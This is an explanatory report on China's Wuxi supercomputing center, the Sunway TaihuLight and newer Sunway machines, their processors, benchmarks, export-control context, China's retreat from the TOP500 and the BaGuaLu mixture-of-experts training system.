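# The National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, Sunway TaihuLight and US Export Controls

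## The Wuxi center and Sunway TaihuLight

The National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi is a publicly funded computing center in Jiangsu province, west of Shanghai. It runs Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer with Chinese-designed processors. The machine held first place in the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest computers from June 2016 to June 2018. Scientists use it mainly for simulations, especially of weather, climate and oceans. The center's researchers have also run very large AI models on a newer Sunway machine. In April 2021 the US Commerce Department added the center to its Entity List. Exporters need a license to send US-controlled items to the foreign organizations on this list.

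That history has made the center a test case for compute governance, which means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting the computing power it needs. The technology that export controls could still deny the center depends on what Chinese engineers had already built without American processors and how well it worked.

### Four organizations

The center, its university partner, the builder of its machines and a nearby military institute are separate organizations, though the separation is weak in some respects. Press reports often treat them as a single organization.

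*The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao et al., 2016) describes the center as a collaboration between Jiangsu province, the city of Wuxi and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The paper is close to the center's own account, since its corresponding author, Yang Guangwen, was the center's director. On 12 March 2016, three months before TaihuLight became public, Wuxi's mayor and a Tsinghua vice-president signed the agreement to build the center. Its stated aims were to improve high-performance computing, train specialists and develop new industries, and the same deal set up an investment fund of 16 billion yuan (China Daily, *Wuxi deepens cooperation with Tsinghua University*, 2016). The city and the university had already founded a joint research institute in 2005 (China Daily, *Wuxi and Tsinghua University pledge further cooperation*, 2016).

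The central government, the province and the city paid for the machine. DatacenterDynamics put the cost at 1.8 billion yuan, then about $270 million, including the building, research and software. These accounts show who funded the center and who operates it, but not which partner legally owns the building and the computer.

Tsinghua supplies much of the Wuxi center's scientific staff. Yang belonged to Tsinghua's computer science department, and Fu Haohuan, the paper's first author, belonged to its center for earth system science. Both also listed the Wuxi center as an affiliation. Much of the published research on TaihuLight is therefore also Tsinghua research.

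The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC) built Sunway TaihuLight, and the Shanghai High Performance IC Design Center designed its processor.

The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, also in Wuxi, is the Chinese military's 56th Research Institute. Two pieces of evidence connect it to TaihuLight. First, in a September 2016 slide presentation, *International HPC Activities*, Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee and an editor of the TOP500, listed NRCPC as the system's vendor and "Jiangnan" as the name of the Chinese development effort that had produced the all-Chinese machine of June 2016. Second, insideHPC reported that the Italian firm Climaveneta won a contract to cool a 100-petaflop supercomputer at the institute, and DatacenterDynamics names the same firm as the supplier of TaihuLight's chillers. The institute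 therefore probably had a direct part in building TaihuLight, which a civilian center now runs, though this evidence does not prove that NRCPC and the institute are one organization.

### From BlueLight to TaihuLight

TaihuLight was NRCPC's second large machine with Chinese processors. The first, Sunway BlueLight, went into the supercomputing center in Jinan in 2011 and entered the TOP500 in 14th place that November. TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Jinan* lists BlueLight with 137,200 cores, in 16-core SW1600 chips, and a peak speed of 1.07 petaflops. TaihuLight's peak is 117 times as high because it has nearly five times as many chips, each about 25 times as fast.

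NRCPC also gave TaihuLight a custom interconnect in place of InfiniBand, a standard commercial technology that BlueLight had used. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, mentions speculation that the ShenWei processors descend from Alpha, an American design of the 1990s, but the designers had published little about the architecture. He also judged that the 2015 US ban on selling Intel's high-end chips to several Chinese centers had probably not affected TaihuLight's schedule, because the machine was already due to use ShenWei parts.

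### Measuring a supercomputer's speed

FLOPS means floating-point operations per second, where an operation is typically one addition or multiplication. A gigaflops is 10^9 FLOPS, a teraflops 10^12, a petaflops 10^15 and an exaflops 10^18. A FLOPS figure is hard to interpret without the precision, which is the number of bits used for each number. Simulations usually need 64 bits (FP64) because small rounding errors accumulate over many steps. AI training can use 16 bits (FP16), and most recent processors run much faster at that precision.

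Peak performance is the speed the hardware could reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. Sustained performance is the speed measured on a real program, and it can be far lower.

The TOP500 ranks computers twice a year by their sustained speed on HPL, also called Linpack, and owners submit results voluntarily. HPL uses FP64 arithmetic to solve a dense system of linear equations, in which nearly every equation involves every unknown. Doubling the number of unknowns quadruples the data and multiplies the arithmetic by eight. On a large problem, the processor can therefore do many operations on each number it fetches from memory, so slow memory has little effect on the measured speed.

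HPCG, a newer benchmark, is designed to be more demanding. It solves a sparse system of equations like those that arise when a scientist divides a physical volume into cells that interact only with their neighbors. A typical row of the matrix has 27 nonzero entries, however large the problem. The processor does only a couple of operations with each entry before it must fetch the next, so memory speed limits performance. *HPCG Update* (Dongarra, Heroux and Luszczek, 2016) describes the two benchmarks as "bookends", with real applications somewhere between them.

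### The SW26010 processor

Each of TaihuLight's 40,960 nodes has a single SW26010 chip and 32 GB of memory. The chip's 260 cores are divided into four groups, each with one management core, 64 compute cores in an eight-by-eight grid, and a controller for its own share of the memory. The management core is a full general-purpose processor that can run an operating system and handle communication. The compute cores run only user programs and cannot handle interrupts, because the designers stripped them down to get as much arithmetic as possible out of the chip.

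The most consequential omission from an SW26010 compute core is the data cache, a small fast memory in which the hardware of an ordinary processor automatically keeps copies of recently used data. Each core instead has 64 KB of scratchpad memory, room for 8,192 FP64 numbers, and the programmer decides what goes in and when. Fu and colleagues note that software can make the scratchpad imitate a cache, but so slowly that most programs need explicit control. Compute cores in the same group can also pass data to each other through their registers, without going through main memory.

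The peak speed follows from these parts. A 256-bit vector instruction works on four FP64 numbers at once, and a combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations on each, so a compute core does 8 operations per cycle. A management core has two such pipelines and does 16. At a clock rate of 1.45 GHz:

- compute cores: 256 × 8 × 1.45 GHz = 2,969.6 gigaflops
- management cores: 4 × 16 × 1.45 GHz = 92.8 gigaflops
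- one chip: 3,062.4 gigaflops, or 3.06 teraflops
- 40,960 chips: 125.4 petaflops

The total exactly matches the peak that TOP500 lists for the machine. Dongarra's slides give the same peak for 32-bit numbers as for 64-bit ones, so a program that can use lower precision gains no arithmetic speed on this chip. This hardly matters for simulation, but it is a real handicap for AI training.

The nodes sit in 40 water-cooled cabinets. Each group of 256 nodes forms a "super node" in which every chip has a fast connection to every other, and a central network joins the 160 super nodes. The system draws 15.4 megawatts when running HPL. Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, its predecessor at the top of the ranking, drew more power and was about a third as fast. Feldman qualifies this efficiency by noting that memory consumes power and TaihuLight has little memory for its size. It has 1.31 petabytes, slightly less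 than Japan's K computer, which has less than a tenth of TaihuLight's peak speed.

### Fast arithmetic, slow memory

On HPL, TaihuLight sustained 93.0 petaflops, or 74% of its peak, a better share than Tianhe-2 or Titan, then the fastest American machine. On HPCG it managed 0.371 petaflops. The results for June 2016 show how far the two measures can diverge:

| System | HPL, petaflops | Share of peak | HPCG, petaflops | Share of peak |
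|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight | 93.0 | 74% | 0.371 | 0.3% |
| Tianhe-2 | 33.9 | 62% | 0.580 | 1.1% |
| Titan | 17.6 | 65% | 0.322 | 1.2% |
| Sequoia | 17.2 | 85% | 0.330 | 1.6% |
| K computer | 10.5 | 93% | 0.554 | 4.9% |

The K computer, with about a ninth of TaihuLight's speed on HPL, was half as fast again on HPCG.

Dongarra identified the cause in a technical report published on the day of the ranking. An SW26010 can do 3.06 trillion operations per second but read only 136.5 billion bytes in that time, a ratio of 22.4 operations per byte. Intel's Knights Landing, a many-core chip of the same year, had a ratio of 7.2. DatacenterDynamics quotes him as calling this "an imbalance or an overcapacity of floating point operations" and saying that many real applications would run far below the peak rate. He also criticized the "modest interconnect performance" in a journal note, *Sunway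 TaihuLight supercomputer makes its appearance* (2016).

By a rough estimate, memory bandwidth limits an SW26010 to about 1.1% of its peak when it multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector. The multiplication takes two operations per matrix entry, and each FP64 entry occupies 8 bytes, so each byte supports at most a quarter of an operation. At 136.5 GB per second, the chip can do at most 34 gigaflops, before any loss to the network or to waiting. Better software could not have raised the HPCG score far above 1.1% of peak. The center did improve on its first result, but TOP500 (2026) lists the machine at 0.481 petaflops, or 0.4% of peak.

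The computational scientist Karl Rupp (2016) thought the criticism somewhat overdone. He argued that processors' arithmetic speed had been growing faster than their memory speed for years, and that the SW26010 simply followed the trend. Knights Landing achieved its good ratio only for data that fit into 16 GB of special fast memory. Beyond that, the ratio rose to about 26 operations per byte, which was worse than the SW26010's. But Rupp put the ratios of competing processors at 8 to 10, and conceded that TaihuLight's was well above them and that the machine might be a step back for average applications.

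Later machines support part of his argument. In an appendix to his *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), Dongarra gives HPCG scores of 0.6% of peak for El Capitan and 0.7% for Frontier, two leading American systems. A score below 1% has become normal. TaihuLight's share is still only about half of theirs, and Japan's Fugaku, at 2.8%, is evidence that designers who put memory first can achieve a higher share.

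### Rewriting programs for the machine

Existing scientific programs usually run on TaihuLight without changes, but only on the management cores, which provide 3% of the chip's peak performance. To use the rest, programmers have to restructure the code at several levels. They divide the problem among nodes with MPI, the standard system for passing messages between computers, and among the four core groups of each chip with MPI or OpenMP. The hard part is spreading each core group's work over its 64 compute cores, which have no data cache.

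There are two main ways to program the compute cores. With Athread, a low-level library, the programmer writes separate code for the management core and the compute cores. The management core starts the threads, and each thread copies a block of data from main memory into its scratchpad, computes, and copies the result back. The programmer has to choose blocks that fit into 64 KB and, for good speed, fetch the next block while the core works on the current one. Sunway OpenACC automates part of this work. The programmer marks loops with directives, and the compiler generates the code for the compute cores and the data transfers. NRCPC's version extends the OpenACC standard with finer control over how arrays pass through the scratchpad and a way to pack scattered variables into one transfer.

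The Community Atmosphere Model (CAM), one of the most widely used climate models, is an example. Its code had grown over decades for conventional processors. Fu and colleagues first ran it on the management cores alone, coupled to a land model, for three simulated years, and checked the main variables and the conservation of mass and energy. After these checks, they moved work to the compute cores. They restructured by hand the dynamical core, which calculates the motion of the air. For the rest, they used tools that translate source code automatically, partly because climate scientists wanted to keep a single version of the model. Much of the effort went into shrinking the data that each loop needs at one time. According to Dongarra's slides, the CAM code grew from 20,000 lines to 100,000, and the work took ten people. A simulation of how materials separate into phases was easier, growing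 from 12,000 lines to 20,000 with three people and some help.

In September 2016, 35 applications ran on the system, six of them at full scale, and the center had 20 staff to help users optimize their programs. Yang acknowledged the software bottleneck the next year, when China Daily's *Wuxi-made supercomputer sprints to defend its throne* (2017) reported that shortages of application software had limited the machine's performance and that the center was making progress on them. By July 2023, TaihuLight had supported more than 1,000 application projects, according to *实探“神威·太湖之光”* (杨, 2023), a newspaper reporter's account of a visit. That figure includes projects of every size and does not show how many used the compute cores well.

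### Two Gordon Bell Prizes

The best evidence that skilled teams could use them comes from the Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery awards each year for outstanding applications of supercomputers. Three of the six finalists in 2016 ran on TaihuLight. Dongarra told the blog of SC16, that year's main supercomputing conference, that all three had scaled to about 8 million cores. Two of them, simulations of ocean waves and of phase separation, sustained 30 to 40 petaflops. Both used explicit methods, which calculate each grid cell's next state directly from the current state of its neighbors. The third, a model of the atmosphere, had reached only 1.5 petaflops at that point. It used an implicit method, which solves one huge system of equations for all the cells at every step. This allows much longer time steps but requires heavy memory traffic and communication.

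The atmospheric model won, the first such victory for a Chinese team. In the final version, *10M-Core Scalable Fully-Implicit Solver for Nonhydrostatic Atmospheric Dynamics*, Chao Yang, Wei Xue and colleagues reported 7.95 petaflops on more than 10.5 million cores, solving for over 770 billion unknowns at a horizontal resolution of 488 meters. The solver reached about 6% of the machine's peak, roughly twenty times the machine's share on HPCG, even though the two workloads are similar.

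The 2017 Gordon Bell Prize went to *18.9-Pflops Nonlinear Earthquake Simulation on Sunway TaihuLight*, in which Fu Haohuan and colleagues modeled the 1976 Tangshan earthquake at a resolution of 8 meters, with ground motion at frequencies of up to 18 hertz. To reduce the demand on main memory, they had neighboring compute cores exchange boundary data through their registers. They also compressed data on the way to and from main memory, which doubled the largest problem that would fit and raised the speed by 24%. The simulation reached 18.9 petaflops, or 15% of the machine's peak. Similar software on Titan had reached 11.8% of peak, although Titan had about five times as much memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. Dongarra's diagnosis of the hardware was right, but a strong team with enough time could work around a good part of the memory problem.

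### The ranking since 2018

TaihuLight led four consecutive TOP500 lists before dropping to second place in June 2018, behind the American machine Summit. It stayed in the top four until the end of 2021. It ranked 24th in November 2025 and 30th in November 2026, with the same 93.0 petaflops as ten years before. The current leader, LineShine at the supercomputing center in Shenzhen, runs HPL at 2.198 exaflops, nearly 24 times as fast as TaihuLight. It is the first system in China to head the list since TaihuLight (TOP500, 2026). TaihuLight is the only system ever listed for the Wuxi center, and the newer Sunway machine does not appear.

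## The newer Sunway supercomputer and what has been disclosed about it

TaihuLight's successor came out of a Chinese program to build exascale computers, which reach at least one exaflops. Research papers call it the New Generation Sunway, and the press calls it OceanLight or OceanLite. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from papers by scientists who ran programs on it. The rest comes from press reports and conference talks, often with unnamed sources.

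### Three exascale prototypes

In 2018 Chinese state media reported that China had completed three exascale prototypes. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* lists them as a Sunway system from the Wuxi center, Tianhe-3 from the center in Tianjin, and a machine by the company Sugon for the center in Shenzhen. The plan was to have at least one full-size machine by 2020, according to TOP500's *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype*.

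TOP500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* gives the program's targets as a theoretical peak of one exaflops, at least 10 petabytes of memory, and 30 gigaflops per watt. Most other countries wanted an exaflops on the HPL benchmark instead. The planners also wanted "self-controllable" technology, which in practice meant mostly Chinese hardware and software.

In a talk at the SC21 conference in November 2021, David Kahaner of the Asian Technology Information Program said that Sugon's two-exaflops system, planned for Shenzhen in 2022, would probably be late. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* explains that the system's processor was a Chinese version of an AMD design, and that AMD's Chinese partner had been on the US Entity List since 2019. Kahaner said the Sunway machine and Tianhe-3, which both used Chinese processors,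 were running.

### The SW26010-Pro processor

The newer Sunway machine has one SW26010-Pro chip per node. The chip keeps the layout of TaihuLight's SW26010 and enlarges nearly every part of it. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer*, set the two side by side, and The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* gives more exact speeds for the new one:

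| | SW26010 | SW26010-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Core groups | 4 | 6 |
| Cores | 260 | 390 |
| Vector width of compute cores | 256 bits | 512 bits |
| Peak speed, FP64 | 3.06 teraflops | 14.03 teraflops |
| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 136.5 GB/s | 307.2 GB/s |
| Operations per byte | 22.4 | 45.7 |
| Scratchpad per compute core | 64 KB | 256 KB |

The chip has 50 percent more cores than TaihuLight's, and each compute core handles eight FP64 numbers at once instead of four. These two changes explain only about a threefold gain, so the clock must also be faster. If the management cores still do 16 operations per cycle, all 390 cores do 16, for a total of 6,240 per cycle. A peak of 14.03 teraflops then requires a clock speed of about 2.25 GHz, compared with TaihuLight's 1.45 GHz. The Next Platform estimated 2.22 GHz using a rougher calculation.

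The scratchpad is larger, and programmers can set aside 32 or 128 KB of it as an ordinary data cache, which the SW26010's compute cores lack. But arithmetic speed grew more than fourfold while memory bandwidth grew only 2.25-fold, which doubled the imbalance that Dongarra criticized in TaihuLight.

The other large change is fast FP16 arithmetic. The Next Platform gives a peak of 55.3 teraflops for FP16, about four times the rate for FP64 or FP32. An FP16 number also takes a quarter of the space of an FP64 number, so the chip has to do about 360 operations on each number it fetches to reach its peak at either precision. This high ratio suits the large dense matrix multiplications of AI training. The chip is still slow compared with a graphics processor of its time. *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (Xin Liu, Chu Guo and colleagues, 2021)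 puts its FP16 speed at 17% of that of Nvidia's A100, and its memory bandwidth at 20%.

The Next Platform also wrote that the Chinese foundry SMIC made the SW26010-Pro on a 14-nanometer process and the SW26010 on a 28-nanometer process. The article gives no source, and the outlet had already assumed 14 nanometers in February 2021, when it was guessing at the design. The claim is plausible but rests on one publication.

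### Size and speed

The papers give similar figures for the machine's size. Yong Liu, Xin Liu and colleagues used 107,520 nodes with 41.9 million cores in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), and Zhu and colleagues used 108,960 nodes. At 14.03 teraflops per node, either count gives a peak slightly above 1.5 exaflops, twelve times TaihuLight's. The smaller count gives 10.3 petabytes of memory, just above the program's target.

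On HPCG, a benchmark limited by memory speed, Zhu and colleagues reached 5.91 petaflops, or 0.4% of peak. TaihuLight's best result was the same share of its peak, although the new chip has less memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. They achieved this by using the available bandwidth efficiently. In single-process tests, their program used 73% of the theoretical memory bandwidth and ran 59 times as fast as the reference code on a management core. The score would have placed sixth on the June 2026 HPCG list, just ahead of the American machine Aurora.

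They then solved the same problem without storing the matrix, a method the benchmark's rules forbid. Because the grid is regular, a program can calculate the matrix's entries as it needs them. This raised the speed to 27.6 petaflops. Scientists who can write their programs this way lose much less speed to the machine's slow memory than the official HPCG score implies.

The HPL figures are all second-hand. In October 2021, The Next Platform reported a sustained speed of 1.05 exaflops against a peak of 1.3, and Data Center Dynamics reported that Kahaner gave the same numbers at SC21. The Next Platform had first heard about the March 2021 run that April from a contact at a Chinese facility, who spoke off the record. In June 2026, the same outlet published a higher figure in Morgan (2026), *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*. Morgan gave the result as 1.22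 petaflops, evidently a slip for exaflops, and qualified it with "I think".

The two figures may not contradict each other. A peak of 1.3 exaflops corresponds to about 93,000 nodes, so the first run could have used only part of the machine. Both results are also 81% of peak (1.05 of 1.3 exaflops and 1.22 of 1.5). Either the machine kept the same efficiency when it ran at full size, or someone scaled up the first result. Dongarra told the South China Morning Post that the Chinese exascale machines "have not run the benchmarks" (Ling, in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*). If the leaked results are right, China passed an exaflops on HPL more than a year before the American machine Frontier went into production in May 2022. The application papers leave little doubt that the hardware was capable of reaching that speed.

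### An unsettled location

Nobody outside the project has established where the machine is. The Next Platform placed it at the Wuxi center in 2022, but in 2026 Morgan, writing for the same outlet, placed it at the supercomputing center in Qingdao. A 2018 plan had named Jinan, home of the older Sunway BlueLight, as the site.

The Wuxi center's staff clearly have access to the newer Sunway. They co-wrote several of the papers, and the center's drug-screening software, SWDOCKP2, reportedly runs on 39 million cores, while TaihuLight has only 10.6 million. At 390 cores per chip, 39 million cores would be exactly 100,000 nodes of the newer machine. But scientists routinely use supercomputers in other cities, so this evidence doesn't establish where the machine is.

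### Simulating Google's quantum processor

The best-known calculation on the newer Sunway machine is a simulation of a quantum computer. In 2019 Google announced that its Sycamore processor, which has 53 quantum bits (qubits), had taken 200 seconds to finish a task that would take the supercomputer Summit 10,000 years. Google called this "quantum supremacy", meaning that a quantum computer had done something no ordinary computer could do in a practical amount of time.

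The task was to sample from a random quantum circuit. Sycamore applied 20 cycles of randomly chosen operations, called gates, to its qubits and then measured them, which yields a string of 53 zeros and ones. The circuit makes some strings more likely than others. Sycamore produced a million strings, but noise corrupted nearly all of them. The fidelity was about 0.2%, which made the million strings equivalent to roughly 2,000 perfect samples.

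An ordinary computer has to calculate amplitudes, the complex numbers that determine how likely each string is. There are 2^53 of them, and storing them all in FP32 would take around 70 petabytes, about seven times the newer Sunway machine's memory. Yong Liu and colleagues used tensor contraction instead, which trades memory for extra arithmetic:

1. They wrote each gate as a tensor, an array of numbers with several indices. Two gates that act on the same qubit one after the other share an index.
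2. They contracted the tensors in pairs. A contraction multiplies two tensors and sums over the indices they share, leaving a single tensor. When only a single number remains, it is the amplitude of one string.
3. They searched for a good order of contraction, since the order can change the amount of work by orders of magnitude. For Sycamore's circuit, a search program called CoTenGra found an order with about a millionth of the work of a poor one.
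4. They sliced the network. Fixing the value of some shared indices splits the calculation into smaller ones that fit into a node's memory and run independently until the computer adds up the results.

For a larger test circuit with 100 qubits, the team fixed six indices with 32 possible values each. This split the calculation of each amplitude into 32^6, or about a billion, independent pieces, so the program could use 42 million cores in parallel.

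The reported speeds and the reported time come from different circuits. On the 100-qubit circuit, the program sustained 1.2 exaflops in FP32, or 80% of peak, and 4.4 exaflops in mixed FP32 and FP16. On Sycamore's circuit, it reached 60 petaflops in FP32, or 4% of peak. The best contraction order for Sycamore's circuit mostly pairs a huge tensor with a tiny one, so the chip does little arithmetic on each number and waits for memory.

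The paper's abstract gives 304 seconds as the time for sampling Sycamore, but the run did not repeat Sycamore's task. It fixed 32 of the 53 qubits and calculated the amplitudes of the roughly two million strings that differ only in the other 21. These strings share most of the calculation, so computing all their amplitudes takes about as much work as computing one. Sycamore's samples could differ in any of the 53 qubits. In an appendix, Yong Liu and colleagues estimated that matching Sycamore's output would take seven days, by multiplying the 304 seconds by 2,000, the number of perfect samples equivalent to that output. In their companion paper, Xin Liu and colleagues timed one perfect sample at 276 seconds and extrapolated to 6.4 days.

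*Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, and work on the newer Sunway machine made up three of the six nominations that year (Inside Quantum Technology's *2021 Gordon Bell Prize goes to Chinese researchers' exascale-powered quantum supremacy challenge*). The result showed that the estimate of 10,000 years was too high by a factor of about half a million. IBM researchers had already disputed that estimate, arguing that Summit could do the job in 2.55 days by using its disks, but they never ran the calculation. The Sunway simulation showed that Sycamore's task was within reach of a classical supercomputer, although Sycamore was still about 3,000 times as fast.

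That claim still held for newer quantum processors. Xin Liu and colleagues estimated that they would need about five years to produce a single perfect sample from the hardest circuit of Zuchongzhi 2.1, a 60-qubit Chinese processor. For Sycamore, they expected faster memory and the reuse of intermediate results to cut the time to about an hour and a half. Yong Liu and colleagues cite a follow-up study by other researchers, who claimed to produce a million uncorrelated samples with almost the same amount of computation as correlated ones.

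Simulation also became a way to check quantum hardware. Google had estimated the fidelity of its hardest circuits from simplified versions. Xin Liu and colleagues calculated the fidelity exactly for three smaller circuits, two from Sycamore and one from Zuchongzhi 2.0, and got slightly lower values, such as 0.73% instead of the estimated 0.9%. Work on both simulation and verification continued on the same machine. *Lifetime-based Optimization for Simulating Quantum Circuits on a New Sunway Supercomputer* (2022) treats memory access as the main bottleneck, and *Validating quantum-supremacy experiments with exact and fast tensor network contraction* (2022) covers verification.

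### Why the machine is missing from the TOP500

The newer Sunway machine would have led the TOP500 in 2021 if its operators had submitted the leaked result, since Japan's Fugaku held first place with 0.442 exaflops. By then China had already begun to hold back its fastest computers. Two Chinese systems of about 260 and 315 petaflops were on the provisional list in 2019 but disappeared before publication, according to an HPCwire report cited by Data Center Dynamics. Both would have beaten the leader at the time, Summit. *China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'* (Li and Perez) cites unnamed sources who said that Chinese decision makers had withheld new Sugon machines in 2019 to avoid inflaming the trade dispute with the United States.

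Later accounts differ on when China stopped submitting systems to the TOP500. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) puts China's last HPL submission in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates the halt to around 2021, after the United States had put Sugon and the Wuxi center on the Entity List. In 2022 an unnamed Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post, in *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, that submissions had "halted indefinitely". These accounts best fit a gradual retreat in which China withheld individual machines in 2019, kept its exascale systems off the list in 2021, and had generally stopped submitting by 2022.

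Dongarra, the best-placed outside witness, told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese colleagues had said they were not permitted to submit (Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*). This is evidence of an order from above, but not of the reason for it. After a workshop in Beijing, he speculated to Ling that holding first place might provoke further American restrictions. In 2021, The Next Platform collected other guesses from laboratory managers and its own sources, but could not confirm any of them. One was that China did not want to take first place only to lose it to Frontier within months. The researchers still wanted recognition, and their entries for the Gordon Bell Prize made the newer Sunway machine known abroad without an official HPL score.

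### The return with LineShine

LineShine entered the TOP500 list in first place in June 2026 and still led it that November. It is at the Shenzhen center where the Sugon machine was once expected. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it reaches 80% of its peak performance on HPL while drawing 42.2 megawatts. It has no graphics processors or other accelerators. Its LX2 processors have 304 Arm cores each, and the manufacturer's identity is not public.

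LineShine's designers addressed the Sunway machines' main weakness, which was low memory bandwidth relative to computing speed. Each LX2 has 32 GB of fast memory in the same package, with a bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second, according to Dongarra. To reach its peak of 60.3 teraflops, the chip must perform about 15 operations per byte from that memory, a third of the SW26010-Pro's ratio. LineShine also took first place on HPCG, with 22.0 petaflops. On a mixed-precision benchmark closer to AI work, it came fourth at 7.92 exaflops, less than half the speed of the American leader, El Capitan.

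Addison Snell of the analyst firm Intersect360 Research said the disclosure surprised him more than the speed did. Tom's Hardware suggests two reasons for the disclosure: the developers reportedly used no public money, which makes publicity less risky politically, and an all-Chinese design leaves Washington few parts to cut off.

On the November 2026 list, China had 18 systems and the United States had 163 (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). TOP500 noted that China had reported no other large system.

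## BaGuaLu and AI training on Sunway machines

TaihuLight's processor has slow memory and gains no speed from lower precision, both of which are handicaps for AI. Researchers at Tsinghua and the Wuxi center began adapting neural networks to it soon after the machine opened. BaGuaLu, a system for training AI models on the newer Sunway machine, later used several methods they introduced, at a much larger scale.

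### Neural networks on TaihuLight

Fang, Fu and colleagues (2017) wrote *swDNN*, a software library for convolution, the operation that took up more than 90% of the computing time in most image-recognition networks. A convolution slides a small filter over an image and, at each position, multiplies the filter values by the pixels and adds up the results. The team calculated that compute cores reading directly from main memory would reach only 0.32% of their peak speed. To avoid this, they loaded blocks of the image into the scratchpads and had the cores share data through their registers, which cut the demand on main memory almost tenfold. The library reached 1.6 teraflops in FP64, or 54% of peak. In more than 100 test settings, it ran 1.9 to 9.8 times as fast as Nvidia's library on a K40m, a graphics card from 2013.

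That comparison favored the Sunway chip, because neural networks at the time normally trained in FP32. The K40m is three times as fast in FP32 as in FP64, while the SW26010 gains no speed in FP32. *Optimizing convolutional neural networks on the sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (2018) puts the library at nearly half the K40m's speed in FP32.

*swCaffe* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2019) adapted Caffe, a popular program for training whole networks, to the SW26010. On AlexNet, an older network, one SW26010 was 19% faster than the K40m, which spent over 40% of its time fetching data from its host computer. On the newer ResNet-50, whose layers do less arithmetic on each number they fetch, the Sunway chip ran at only 21% of the K40m's speed.

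swCaffe spread the work over many nodes by data parallelism. Each node holds a full copy of the network, processes its own share of the images, and calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter. The nodes then average their gradients and all make the same update. This exchange is awkward on TaihuLight, because heavy traffic between super nodes gets only a quarter of the full bandwidth. The team renumbered the nodes so that the largest transfers stayed inside a super node. With 1,024 nodes, ResNet-50 then trained up to 928 times as fast as on one. That is roughly the speed of 200 K40m cards, from 2.5% of the machine.

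### Who built BaGuaLu

Ma, He and colleagues presented their system in the paper *BaGuaLu* on 5 April 2022 at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming. Of the 25 authors, 17 were at Tsinghua, five at Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, and three at DAMO Academy, the research arm of the technology company Alibaba. Three of the Tsinghua authors also belonged to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit institute. *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer*, in Tom's Hardware, credits the work to NRCPC, but no author listed NRCPC as an affiliation.

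The paper does not name the Wuxi center either, but the two are indirectly connected. Five BaGuaLu authors also wrote a paper in the same conference session about searching a huge graph with 40 million cores, with a co-author who worked at the center.

The paper dates the model to April 2021. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-author, mentioned June when he described a 100-trillion-parameter model in a podcast interview, transcribed in Smith's *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022). He was probably referring to the same project.

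### Where 174 trillion parameters come from

BaGuaLu trains transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which passes each token separately through two large matrices. These matrices contain most of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

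A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward part of a layer with many alternatives, called experts. A small network, the gate, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the best one or few. Developers can therefore add parameters by adding experts, without adding much arithmetic per token. This requires more memory, and more communication because a token's expert may be on another node.

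In the largest BaGuaLu model, an expert's first matrix turns the 4,096 numbers that represent a token into 73,728, and the second turns these back into 4,096. The total follows from the number of experts:

- one expert: 2 × 4,096 × 73,728 = 604 million parameters
- one layer: 96,000 experts, or 58 trillion parameters
- three layers: 174 trillion parameters

A token that goes to one expert per layer uses about 1.8 billion of these parameters, or one in 96,000. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so it does roughly a hundred times as much arithmetic per token as BaGuaLu's experts.

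The Next Platform could not see how the machine could hold 174 trillion parameters without shrinking each to 4 bits. It had started from the 14.5-trillion-parameter version, apparently assuming that this filled the memory. But that version takes up only 58 terabytes in FP32, and 96,000 nodes have 9.2 petabytes of memory. The largest model puts one expert per layer on each node. Training with the common Adam optimizer typically takes 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself, its gradient, a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. At 1.8 billion parameters per node, that comes to 29 GB of the node's 96 GB, so the model fits without any unusual number format.

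### Running one model on 96,000 nodes

BaGuaLu runs a single process on each node, which controls all six of the chip's core groups. If it ran one process per core group, each process would have only 16 GB of memory, and 576,000 processes would have to communicate instead of 96,000.

The model and the data also have to be divided among the nodes. In data parallelism, which swCaffe uses, nodes hold copies of the same parameters and average their gradients. In expert parallelism, nodes hold different experts, so in every mixture-of-experts layer each node has to send its tokens to the nodes that hold the chosen experts and collect the results. BaGuaLu combines the two in a scheme called MoDa. As on TaihuLight, the network is slower between groups of 256 nodes than within them, and MoDa takes this into account when placing experts and copies. The largest model has as many experts in a layer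 as there are nodes, so there is no such choice in placing its experts.

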